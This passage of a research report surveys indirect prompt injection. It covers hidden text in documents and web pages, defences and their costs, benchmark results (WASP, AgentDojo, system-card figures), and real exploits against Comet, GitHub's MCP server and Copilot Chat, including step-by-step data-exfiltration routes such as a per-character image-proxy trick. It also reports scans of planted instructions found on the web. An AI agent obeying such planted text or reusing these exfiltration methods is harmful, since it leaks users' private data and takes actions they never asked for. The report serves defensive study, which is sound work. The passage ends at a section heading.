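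The products probably differ because they read files differently. When Li gave the extracted text from four of the attacks directly to three current models, all three repeated the attacker's version every time. Claude Code and Antigravity, the two products that did best overall, unpacked the files and inspected their parts.

Liu and Ming's tests of PDFs support the same explanation. They identified 25 ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from its displayed text, and tried them on seven commercial AI services with ordinary requests for summaries and short answers. Each service repeated the attacker's text in at least one of ten attempts for 12 to 21 of the methods. Most of the methods that worked did so in eight or more attempts. No service produced the attacker's text in 1,260 control runs that used the same visible text without the trick. Three Anthropic models of different sizes failed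 on the same 15 methods, which suggests that they shared the software that reads PDFs.

Both studies concern files that a user uploads. An attacker could put such a file on a template site or document host, but a system that found it through search might discard the hidden passage before the model received it.

### Hidden instructions on web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common ways to hide instructions within the visible elements of ordinary web pages were matching the text to its background, covering it with another element, and placing it outside the visible area. Site operators wrote most of the instructions in the study, and they control headers and styling that a commenter can't change.

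Khodayari and colleagues also took 100 pages with different planted instructions and asked 13 models to summarise four versions of each:

| Version of the page | Runs in which the model followed the instruction | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot from an automated browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

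The researchers think that plain text did worst because it removes the signs that someone hid the instruction, such as a tag or a styling rule. The low figures for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading because many of these inputs were too long for the smaller models. The snapshot is a fairer comparison, but it may have left out some hidden instructions, in which case the model had nothing to follow.

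*Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) tested prompts hidden with fonts that display one character and store another. Hidden prompts about a corporate slogan succeeded in 46.67% of HTML tests and 70% of PDF tests. The paper suggests that HTML markup interfered with the prompts. An attacker can put a custom font in an uploaded document but usually not in a forum comment.

### Reading only the displayed text

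A retrieval system can avoid most hidden text by rendering each page as a browser would and having a vision model or text-recognition program read the image. The main drawback is the extra computation. Li estimates that rendering a document and reading it with a vision model takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as extracting its text. In Liu and Ming's tests on academic papers, rendering a PDF and recognising its text took more than 20 seconds on average.

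A company may therefore do this only for short documents. When Liu and Ming gave their PDFs to Gemini's web chat, none of the 25 methods worked at lengths of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages. Liu and Ming infer that the service had switched to extracting text without telling the user.

Software can instead use the file's own rules to work out what a person would see. Li built a defence called Prism that does this for Word and Excel files in about half a millisecond each. It removes text marked as hidden, adds footers and applies number formats. In a test on 28 new documents, three models gave the attacker's version in all 84 answers when they were given ordinary extracted text, and in none when they were given Prism's text. But a file's rules don't always determine what people can see. Prism's fast check missed text half a point high, and slides usually need the slower method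 of drawing the page, which takes about 12 seconds.

Reading only the displayed text also discards useful material. Li found speaker notes in 71% of 312 ordinary presentations, and these notes may explain what the slides don't. If a chart is described only in its alternative text, a text-based system that ignores that text can't answer questions about the chart. On a forum, a strict filter could remove every spoiler and collapsed reply, including accurate ones.

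Text can also be displayed without people noticing it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, an October 2025 post for Brave, Chaikin and Sahib describe hiding instructions in an image as faint light-blue text on yellow. When a user took a screenshot with Comet's assistant, the software recovered the words and passed them to the model as if they were part of the user's request. Brave makes a competing browser and gives no success rate, but the demonstration shows that looking at an image isn't enough to rule out hidden instructions if the software can detect fainter text than a person can.

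### Comparing versions and flagging differences

A system can also keep both versions and flag any text that appears in only one. *PhantomLint* (2025) argues that a detector shouldn't depend on how the attacker hid the text, because there are too many ways to hide it. Liu and Ming's test of OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor with built-in safety filters, supports this. The extractor removed nearly zero-sized text and switched-off layers but let white, transparent and off-page text through. The AI service Kimi mostly dropped hidden paragraphs but still accepted a few hidden characters added to the end of a visible code.

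Comparison can flag harmless files because they contain differences too. One Prism mode, which compares an extractor's output with Prism's own reconstruction, flagged 5 of 193 ordinary Office files (2.6%). Several of those did contain text that people couldn't see, such as words outside the edge of a slide.

Liu and Ming wrote a faster scanner that looks for the structures behind their 25 methods without drawing the page. It found signs of hidden text in 0.48% of 5,000 PDFs from the web. At that rate, a host with a million similar files would have 4,800 to check. The scanner also gave 6.8% of academic papers a high-confidence warning about their fonts. They inspected 30 of these warnings and found that all were harmless, mostly the result of the typesetting software that academics use. They recommend the scanner for choosing files to examine further, not for blocking them.

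Platforms could use the same comparison to help their moderators. A forum or code host already has the source of every post, so it could display invisible characters and comments hidden in the source in the moderation queue. This would take less work than having every AI company inspect the same post, but it would help only on platforms that adopted it.

### Removing invisible characters

Deleting invisible characters takes very little computation. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of instructions planted in social-web content, includes this step before its test system indexes a page. The system can also remove hidden elements and use NFKC, a Unicode procedure, to replace variant characters with standard ones.

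Deleting invisible characters can damage legitimate text. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner to keep parts of a word from connecting, and several Indian scripts use joiners to select the right letter form. Arabic and Hebrew texts sometimes need invisible marks to keep punctuation and Latin words in the correct order. Many emoji are made of simpler emoji linked by a joiner, and the flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters. Unicode's NFKC normalization also causes errors, such as turning 10² into 102.

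A filter can avoid much of this damage by deleting tag characters only outside valid flag emoji and keeping joiners in scripts that use them. Each exception gives an attacker more room to hide text, and the filter does not remove white text or HTML comments.

### False text in plain view

None of these countermeasures would stop the broadband comment from earlier in this report, because it appears in the source, on the displayed page and in the extracted text. A comparison would find no difference, and a system that read only the displayed page would still receive the false recommendation. Hiding a false claim can make it easier to catch, because a scanner can look for hidden text, so an attacker whose claim already sounds plausible to moderators has little reason to hide it.

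## Demonstrations of instructions planted in comments, issues, documents and reviews

Planted instructions do the most damage when the AI system can take actions, so researchers test them on agents that can, for example, delete a project or open an inbox. Some researchers run agents many times on copies of websites and count how often an attack works. Others attack a real product to show that the attack is possible.

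### Attackers with an ordinary account

In many early tests, the attacker controlled the whole page that the agent visited. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) object that such an attacker has no need to hijack an agent, because someone who can rewrite a shop's checkout page can already collect card numbers from every visitor. Their test gives the attacker only the rights of an ordinary user.

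The researchers, most of them at Meta, set up private copies of GitLab, a code-hosting site, and of a forum much like Reddit, and filled both with pages from the real sites. The attacker could open issues and comment on GitLab, and write posts and comments on the forum, but could not change a page's layout, create pop-ups or edit other people's comments. The researchers then gave an agent with access to a user's account a small task on a page containing planted text, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue.

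The planted text pushed the agent towards one of 21 other goals. On GitLab these included deleting the user's project, adding the attacker as an owner and sending an access token to the attacker's server. On the forum they included changing the email address on the user's account and sending someone a fraudulent message. The researchers combined each goal with two user tasks and two forms of planted text, giving 84 cases per agent.

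They counted two things. A language model read the record of each run and judged whether the planted text had diverted the agent from the user's task. A program then checked the final state of the website to see whether the agent had completed the attacker's goal. The researchers also repeated most of the tests with a warning in the agent's standing instructions not to obey text on web pages:

| Model | Diverted | Completed the attacker's goal | Diverted, with warning | Completed, with warning |
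|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o, with screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 22.6% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | 2.4% | 33.3% | 2.4% |

The planted text diverted o1 in 72 of 84 cases, but o1 completed the attacker's goal in only 14. The warning roughly halved the diversion rate for GPT-4o and made little difference to the other models.

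OpenAI had trained o1 and GPT-4o-mini to give text from outside sources the lowest priority, and the researchers ran o1 in a set-up that used this training. o1 still had the highest rates in the test. When the researchers moved GPT-4o-mini to the same set-up, its diversion rate rose from 34.5% to 53.6%, although it completed none of the attacker's goals. The new set-up also kept a few earlier pages in the model's context, so the training may not have caused the rise.

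These rates apply only when an agent reaches the altered page, because each run sent the agent straight there. In the main results, the planted text also mentioned the user's task. A stranger posting on a public page would have to guess that task, though "comment on this issue" would be a fair guess on GitLab.

### Starting and finishing

Most of the attacker's goals took several steps, and the agents were bad at multi-step tasks. On ordinary tasks from the same two websites, with no planted text, they succeeded between 2% and 21% of the time. The researchers reviewed one set of GPT-4o's runs by hand and found that the agent's first action served the attacker in nearly half of them. It then often clicked on something irrelevant or went back to the user's task.

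Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence" and warn that hijacking could become more effective as agents improve. On that view, o1 had the highest completion rate because it was the most capable agent tested.

So far the prediction has held only in part. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that WASP's original attacks no longer succeed against recent models. Later agents are more capable, but they are also better at ignoring crude planted text. *ceLLMate* (2025) likewise found WASP's fixed attacks too weak to test a defence, so it replaced them with scripts that act as a fully hijacked agent would. These scripts test whether a defence can contain a hijacked agent, but not how often attackers could hijack one.

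Nikolić and colleagues strengthened the attacks instead, using the 12 GitLab goals and Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. They made four changes:

- In WASP, an agent could comment on an issue without reading it. The new task told the agent to choose between two comments according to what the issue described, so it had to read the planted text closely.
- They replaced WASP's conspicuous issue titles with ones that matched the text below.
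- They wrote a new template that presented the planted text as a note from the user, and used it unchanged for nine of the goals.
- They had a second model rewrite the planted text for up to five rounds, using the first agent's reasoning from each failed attempt. This produced new text for the other three goals.

The strengthened attacks succeeded in 17% of runs (±8 percentage points), equivalent to about two of the 12 goals, and in 8% when the agent's instructions included a warning. The margins of error are too wide to show that the warning helped. Each of the three rewritten texts had worked at least once during the rewriting, so some texts that succeed once evidently fail when the attacker tries them again. Nikolić and colleagues call both rates lower bounds because a more persistent attacker might write better text.

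### Simulated bookings and reviews

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that agents have difficulty finishing an attacker's task. The benchmark, from ETH Zurich and the security company Invariant Labs, simulates an office, a workplace chat, a bank and a travel agency. The agent calls software tools that return stored data rather than visiting real websites. The researchers planted text in parts of the data that an outsider could realistically control. A hotel review on a booking site would be one such place.

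The travel agency accounts for 140 of the 629 test cases. One of the attacker's goals there was to have the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o never did both, though it often did one. In the workplace chat, where the agent read web pages and posted messages, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time.

Across all four settings, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 33.9% and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo in 8.4%. The models that did worst at the user's tasks also tended to do worst at the attacker's, much as in WASP. These rates are now of historical interest, but two of the smaller findings bear on public pages:

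- **Names:** Addressing the model and user by their correct names gave a success rate of 47.7%, and leaving both unnamed gave 45.8%. A wrong name for either cut it to about 23%. Someone who posts a comment for unknown readers therefore loses very little by naming nobody.
- **Position:** Planted text worked best near the end of what a tool returned, with success rates of up to 70%. On many forums the newest comment is at the end of the page. Research agents that truncate long pages would cut that comment first, but an agent that reads the whole page may be most vulnerable to it.

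Debenedetti and colleagues also tried restricting the agent's tools. Before the agent read any outside text, the model chose which tools the user's task would need, and the agent could use no others. This lowered the attacks' success rate to 7.5%, since an agent summarising reviews, for example, doesn't need to send email. The restriction can't help when the user's task and the attack need the same tools, as they did in 17% of cases.

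A simulation of this kind can't show whether a real shop's checks would have stopped the review. Nikolić and colleagues included an online shop among their ten test websites and treated its reviews as untrusted, but they planted no attacks there. Evtimov and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an attacker imperceptibly altered a product's photograph and agents then preferred to order that product. Sellers upload their own photographs, so this attack also needs only an ordinary user's rights.

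### Results for models released in 2026

AI companies now publish their own tests of planted instructions, mostly in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, claims its largest gains against prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces the card's comparison with other models. The test comes from the security company Gray Swan, and the figures give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

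| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2% of the time within 15 attempts. If attempts succeeded independently, the 15-attempt rate would be 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3%, so repetition helped the attacker almost as much as it would have with independent attempts.

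The figure for 15 attempts is more relevant to public pages because an attacker can privately test many versions of a comment against the same model the public uses, then post only the one that worked. Moderators and the website's owner would see a single comment.

Anthropic chose to publish a comparison in which its own models take the first four places, though it did not design the test. Gray Swan also ran a public competition on instructions planted in material such as emails, documents and code repositories. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States.

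The result for browsing was better still, with no attack succeeding in any of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, by the statistical rule of three. The Decoder describes the result as applying to Anthropic's own software, so a developer who puts the same model into a different browser may not get the same protection.

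Earlier results show how much the software around a model can affect whether attacks succeed. In a test of browsing agents, Anthropic let an adaptive attacker make 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with the newest safeguards. For Sonnet 4, the safeguards cut the rate from 13.8% to 2.0%. VentureBeat later reported that attackers hijacked the browsing agent based on Opus 4.8 about 31% of the time before safeguards. That doesn't necessarily mean Opus 4.8 is more vulnerable than Opus 4.5, because one rate may be the share of attempts that succeeded and the other the share of environments where any attempt did.

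Comparing companies is harder. When VentureBeat reviewed their safety documents in mid-2026, Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of use. OpenAI had published one test for GPT-5.5, which covered known attacks through connectors, and Google had published none for Gemini 3. OpenAI has since added results for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks made directly through the chat and higher rates for those that arrive through tools and outside content, the route a planted comment takes. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

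### A Reddit comment and the Comet browser

One successful demonstration on a real product proves that every step of an attack can work: a stranger can post the text, the product passes it to the model, the model follows it, and nothing stops the resulting action. Unlike a benchmark, it doesn't give a success rate, because the researchers choose the text and the set-up and seldom report how many attempts failed. The result also applies only to the version they tested.

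*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes Brave's demonstration against Perplexity's Comet browser. A Reddit comment contained instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag. A user reading the thread clicked Comet's button for summarising the page and did nothing else.

Comet sent part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. The assistant could also open other websites in the user's browser, where the user was already logged in to their accounts. Following the comment, it did the following:

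1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied their email address.
2. It went to a variant of Perplexity's web address that the browser treated as a different site, where the user was not logged in, and requested a one-time login code for that email address.
3. It opened the user's Gmail account and read the code.
4. It posted the email address and the code as a reply to the original Reddit comment.

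Anyone who read the reply in time could have taken over the user's Perplexity account. The same-origin policy did not prevent this, because Comet's assistant moved between the sites as the user would.

Brave reported the fault on 25 July 2025. By its account, Perplexity acknowledged the report and made a first fix two days later. Brave tested the fix the next day and found it incomplete. A further test on 13 August suggested that the fault was gone, and Brave published its findings a week later. It then added a note that further testing had shown that Perplexity still hadn't fully prevented this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported the problem again.

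Brave was developing a competing assistant, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the fault. But Brave reports that Perplexity made a first fix, which suggests that Perplexity thought the fault was real. The repeated retests also show why a vendor's announcement of a fix is weak evidence that the fault is gone, because a change can block the wording in the original report and still let a reworded comment through.

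Chaikin and Sahib recommend that a browser keep the user's request apart from the page's text, check each proposed action against that request, and ask the user before any sensitive step. They also suggest keeping the assistant's browsing separate from the user's ordinary browsing, since an assistant that only has to summarise a Reddit thread doesn't need access to the user's email.

### A public issue and private repositories

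A GitHub repository holds a project's files and their history. It can be public or private, and many programmers have both kinds under one account. GitHub provides software that lets an AI agent work with a user's repositories through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* demonstrated an attack through a GitHub issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue in the user's public repository, and the researchers opened one with planted instructions. The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4, to look at the repository's open issues. The agent could also read the private repositories because it worked through the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains.

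The agent read the issue and collected information from the private repositories. It then put the information in a pull request, a proposed change to a project's files, in the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request contained the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The researchers had created the account and its contents for the demonstration.

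By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each use of a tool, so a careful user would have had several chances to stop the leak. Invariant Labs says that many users choose to allow every action and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports the same suspicion, but neither source gives a figure. The habit is plausible because an agent may ask for confirmation dozens of times during legitimate work.

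The GitHub issue was an ordinary one and each tool worked as intended, so Invariant Labs doesn't blame a bug in GitHub's software. It argues that GitHub can't solve the problem alone and that the agent needs a rule limiting it to one repository per session. The company sells software that enforces such rules, but a user could get some of the same protection free by giving the agent a login that covers only the public repository.

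Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, attributes the leak to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Restricting the agent's tools in advance, as in AgentDojo, would not necessarily have prevented this combination, because an agent that maintains a project may well need to read issues and code and open pull requests.

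### A pull request and Copilot Chat

In June 2025, Legit Security found a similar attack path through GitHub's own assistant, Copilot Chat, which answers questions about the page a programmer has open. The company's *CamoLeak* discusses a pull request whose description contained instructions in a comment that the page didn't display. The project's owner received the usual notification, without the hidden text. When a different user opened the pull request and asked Copilot to explain it, Copilot followed the instructions.

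Copilot had the same permissions as the person asking, including access to that person's private repositories. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* names Omer Mayraz as the researcher. He first had Copilot recommend a malicious software package to the user. He then had it encode private text in a link, which would send the text to his server if the user clicked it.

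To steal data without the user clicking anything, Mayraz needed the user's browser to load an image from his server. GitHub's pages block images from outside domains, but GitHub runs a proxy that fetches them. The proxy accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed in advance, so Copilot could not write an address containing the stolen text. Mayraz got around this by having GitHub sign a separate address for each letter and symbol. Copilot then spelled out the private text as a row of invisible images. As the browser loaded them, the proxy requested each one from his server, and the order of the requests gave him the text.

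In this way he obtained the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from a private project. He also had Copilot search the user's code for cloud account keys and send him what it found. Legit Security rates the severity of the Copilot flaw 9.6 out of 10.

GitHub reported that it had fixed the fault as of 14 August 2025 by no longer displaying images in Copilot Chat. This closed the route by which data left without a click, but it didn't stop Copilot from reading or following hidden comments, so the malicious recommendation might still have worked. Invariant Labs mentions that Legit Security also found a vulnerability in GitLab's assistant, GitLab Duo.

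### Documents from strangers

PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork, described earlier, followed the same pattern, with a file found online in place of a comment or an issue.

That attack needed more help than the others because the user had to find the file, trust it and add it to the task. An agent that searched a document host by itself would not need the user to do this, but its search would have to return the attacker's file. Anyone with editing rights to an online document can also add instructions later, even if the user checked it when a colleague first shared it.

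### Reputable domains at both ends

An allowlist works against an attacker who needs the agent to visit an unfamiliar website. In these demonstrations, the agents mostly had no need to:

| Target | Where the planted text was | How the data left |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | A comment on Reddit | A reply on Reddit |
| Claude Desktop with GitHub's MCP software | An issue on GitHub | A pull request on GitHub |
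| Copilot Chat | A pull request on GitHub | GitHub's image proxy |
| Claude Cowork | A file found online | Anthropic's file storage |

The file for Cowork could have come from any website. In the other three cases, the attacker used an ordinary account to plant the text on a well-known company's real domain, which had a valid certificate. In all four cases, the stolen data left through a reputable domain. The Copilot attack was the only one in which the data then went to a server the attacker owned, and GitHub's proxy made that connection rather than the user's browser. The proxy uses githubusercontent.com, which is on Codex's preset allowlist.

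A company could block Reddit and GitHub altogether, but a programmer's agent that can't read GitHub issues is of limited use. The rule that Invariant Labs proposed would instead have let the agent read the public repository and its issues but not the private repositories, even though all of them are on github.com.

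## Attacks found in actual use

Security researchers staged the attacks on Comet, Claude Desktop and Copilot Chat. Several companies and one academic group have searched the web for instructions that other people have planted for AI systems. Forum moderators, journalists and programmers have also come across individual cases.

### Scans of the public web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers looked for well-known phrases that address an AI system, used Google's Gemini model to flag passages that were out of place on their pages, and checked the results by hand. They needed the last two steps because most of the pages with such phrases were articles explaining prompt injection.

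Many of the remaining texts were jokes, such as an invisible request that AI assistants change their tone. Others asked for a favourable mention of a business or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but Google thought these were crude and unlikely to work. Most seemed to be pranks or experiments by the websites' own authors.

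Google found 32% more malicious instructions in the archive for February 2026 than in the one for November 2025. Google gives no totals, so the number could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in the pages the archive saved each month.

The archive includes blogs, forums and comment sections, but very little social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling. Reddit disallows crawling, so it is probably largely missing. Google also doesn't separate text written by site owners from text written by their users, so its report can't show how often attackers exploited somebody else's reputable domain.

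### Who wrote the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues did separate them. They searched about half of the archive's October 2025 edition, 1.2 billion addresses in all, for 3,963 phrases. After removing articles and other harmless matches, they had 12,075 instructions, which they sorted by author:

| Author | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
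| Outsiders whose listings the site carries, such as job advertisements | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users writing comments and similar posts | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the instructions. People outside the site's staff wrote about a fifth, on 106 of the 285 hosts, counting job advertisements and marketplace listings as user-generated content. Comments contained less than 2% of the instructions. They appeared in comments on 127 pages, or roughly one page in nine million. This suggests that openly worded commands in comments were rare in late 2025, though the average can't show what happens on the few pages that searches return repeatedly.

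Many of the instructions weren't attacks on the AI system's user. Khodayari and colleagues added instructions found through two other search services, bringing the total to 15,387. More than half of these were meant to make the AI system produce rubbish. About 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors, for example by telling any AI system that filled in a form to include a particular word. An employer can put such a line in a job advertisement to catch applicants who have an agent apply for them. Another 1,040 promoted a product or other content, and 13 were meant to extract private data.

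Instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and most concentrated on those ranked between 100,000th and one millionth, but rates were also high on some popular job boards, shops and web hosts, which usually publish material from outsiders. These popularity figures are the scans' closest measure of how many planted instructions are on domains that an allowlist might include, although popularity isn't the same as reputation.

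The instructions also tended to last. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then. Operators wrote most of the instructions, so this figure is weak evidence of how quickly moderators remove a stranger's post.

### What the scans could not find

These counts are probably too low, and Khodayari and colleagues call theirs a lower bound. Their search for known English phrases would miss instructions in other languages or unfamiliar wording. Their software also couldn't read text inside images, and a website can show its instructions only to AI visitors and send the archive's crawler a page without them.

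Moderation probably also hides some attempts. If someone posts an instruction and a moderator deletes it an hour later, the archive is unlikely to have saved it, although an AI system may have read it in the meantime.

The largest gap in scanning is planted falsehoods. No search for suspicious phrases would find the broadband comment. A scan would have to check whether the cancellation service exists, and check every other claim on billions of pages.

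### Security companies' warnings

In the same week that Google published its findings, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten live websites and concludes that attackers are actively using the technique. One page tells AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another tells them to delete what looks like a backup folder. Sewani doesn't identify any victims or establish who wrote any of the texts.

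Some of them look more like jokes or self-promotion by the site's owner. One asks AI systems to credit a named consultant and recommend his services. Another claims copyright law forbids an answer, then requests a poem about corn. A third has the label "AI funnies" in the page's code, which Sewani interprets as cover for an attack, though the label may be accurate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* also describes several of the ten as fairly innocuous.

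Nine of the texts were in hidden elements, code comments or metadata, which ordinary visitors usually can't edit, so they probably came from the site's owners or from someone who had broken into the site. Only the deletion command was in the page's visible content, where a user might have been able to post it.

Sewani also suspects organised tooling because the same wording appeared on several domains. Khodayari and colleagues found much more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all instructions, but no evidence of coordination. People who don't know each other can copy the same phrase from an article about prompt injection. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

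*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, has a similar gap between evidence and conclusion. Its main example is a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The advertisement was clearly malicious and far more elaborate than anything Google described. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working ad-review system, and it grades severity by the attacker's intent rather than the outcome. The report also opens by instructing AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, and a careless scan could count that instruction as another attack.

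### Attackers with their own websites

The clearest criminal cases involve websites that the attackers built themselves. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes two. The first was a fake manual for a Python software library. The attackers used hidden text and metadata to tell AI coding agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence, payable by card or cryptocurrency. The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for AI systems to rank it as the official site.

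Zscaler tested both sites on its own agent with 26 models. Four models paid for the licence. The agent had no real money, and it had no spending limit, which made the attack easier. Two models judged the fake DeBank site to be legitimate in at least one test, but no model did when it was also given the real site for comparison.

Zscaler describes these results as measurable real-world impact, although they come from its own sandbox. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the price of the licence, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier scams. Zscaler therefore has no confirmed case of an agent paying. The scammer also used the same page to ask human visitors for money.

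An allowlist would have blocked both websites, but the first attacker also ran ten GitHub repositories that linked to the fake manual and similar sites. An agent restricted to approved domains could have read those repositories but could not have opened the links, while an agent that only ranked pages by reputation might have followed them.

Forcepoint, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler all sell protection against these attacks, and each report says how the company's products help. The websites are still real, but this commercial interest is a reason to rely more on what the companies observed than on how they describe the danger.

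### Marketing campaigns on Reddit

Commercial promotion is the best-documented use of other people's websites. Marketers use forum threads as well as paid articles like those Liu and colleagues bought. 404 Media reported a complaint of covert advertising from the subreddit r/biohackers. The subreddit's moderators responded in late May 2026 by banning new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). Members can now discuss these subjects only in weekly threads.

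In *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, Jacobs explains how the moderators think the advertising works. Someone asks a vague question that many people have opinions about, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation. The thread fills with genuine replies, and then brand names appear among them as if in passing. The accounts have long, ordinary histories, and some belong to real people whom the companies reward for taking part. One moderator said that spotting them had come down to pattern recognition, and worried about punishing honest members by mistake.

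The moderators inferred the advertisers' purpose from those patterns, and ABP Live's *Reddit Community Cracks Down On Alleged AI Manipulation Campaign* treats it as an allegation. The moderators' account is good evidence of repeated attempts, but it doesn't show that any chatbot changed its answers. The confirmed harm was to the forum's members, who can no longer start a thread about their own treatment. The weekly threads may be harder to exploit, because a general title matches fewer searches and a planted comment competes with more comments on the page.

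In another case, the marketer has admitted running the campaign. *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026), written for OtterlyAI, describes the company's 60-day experiment. OtterlyAI, which sells tools for tracking how often AI search mentions a brand, set up four subreddits and generated the activity in them itself. By its own count, AI systems cited the subreddits 474 times. Reddit later removed all four, with their 240 posts, for content manipulation.

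Reddit relies mostly on volunteer moderators, and whoever creates a subreddit becomes its first one. The company therefore controlled moderation in the subreddits it created, and only Reddit could step in. It isn't clear how Reddit identified these communities, but OtterlyAI had published a description of its method, and a company that kept its method quiet might have lasted longer. The 474 citations show that AI systems used posts with manufactured support, though not that the posts were false.

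Reddit has cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and removes nearly two million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026). But these figures cover all spam, and marketing that passes for ordinary conversation is probably among the hardest kinds to detect.

### Hidden requests to reviewers on arXiv

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, by authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. The authors used white text or tiny type to ask AI systems for favourable reviews. Academic reviewers are usually unpaid and short of time, and some paste papers into a chatbot despite rules against it. One co-author defended the practice as a trap for such reviewers, though a request for praise also benefits the paper's authors.

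Nobody has shown that any of the 17 papers was accepted because of its hidden text. Unit 42 includes such papers among the earlier cases it considers mostly low-impact or anecdotal. Reviewers normally receive papers through a journal's or conference's own system, so the arXiv copies may only duplicate the files meant for reviewers. The authors gained little from arXiv's reputation, but their papers show that hidden instructions can get past a platform that screens submissions.

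In 2026, the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers so that AI-written reviews would contain certain phrases. They used these phrases to identify reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to, and rejected nearly 500 papers connected with those reviewers. Hidden text has also turned up in a US court filing, according to *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026).

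### Links to the Pravda network on Wikipedia

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. In March 2025, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst reported nearly 2,000 links to these sites on Wikipedia, across 44 languages. A link in a Wikipedia reference can make a claim look better supported than it is, to readers and to an AI system that retrieves the article.

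The number of links doesn't identify the editors who added them. Some may have worked for the network, but others may have found its articles through a search and mistaken them for ordinary news. The links are therefore evidence that propaganda reached a trusted site, but not that anyone deliberately attacked AI systems.

Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the network's false claims vary widely. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated them in about a third of their answers. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found such claims in 5% of answers. They think chatbots mostly cite the network when reliable sources have written little on the subject, which would fit the results for invented topics. Neither test shows whether the links on Wikipedia affected the chatbots' answers.

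### An issue title and an unauthorised release

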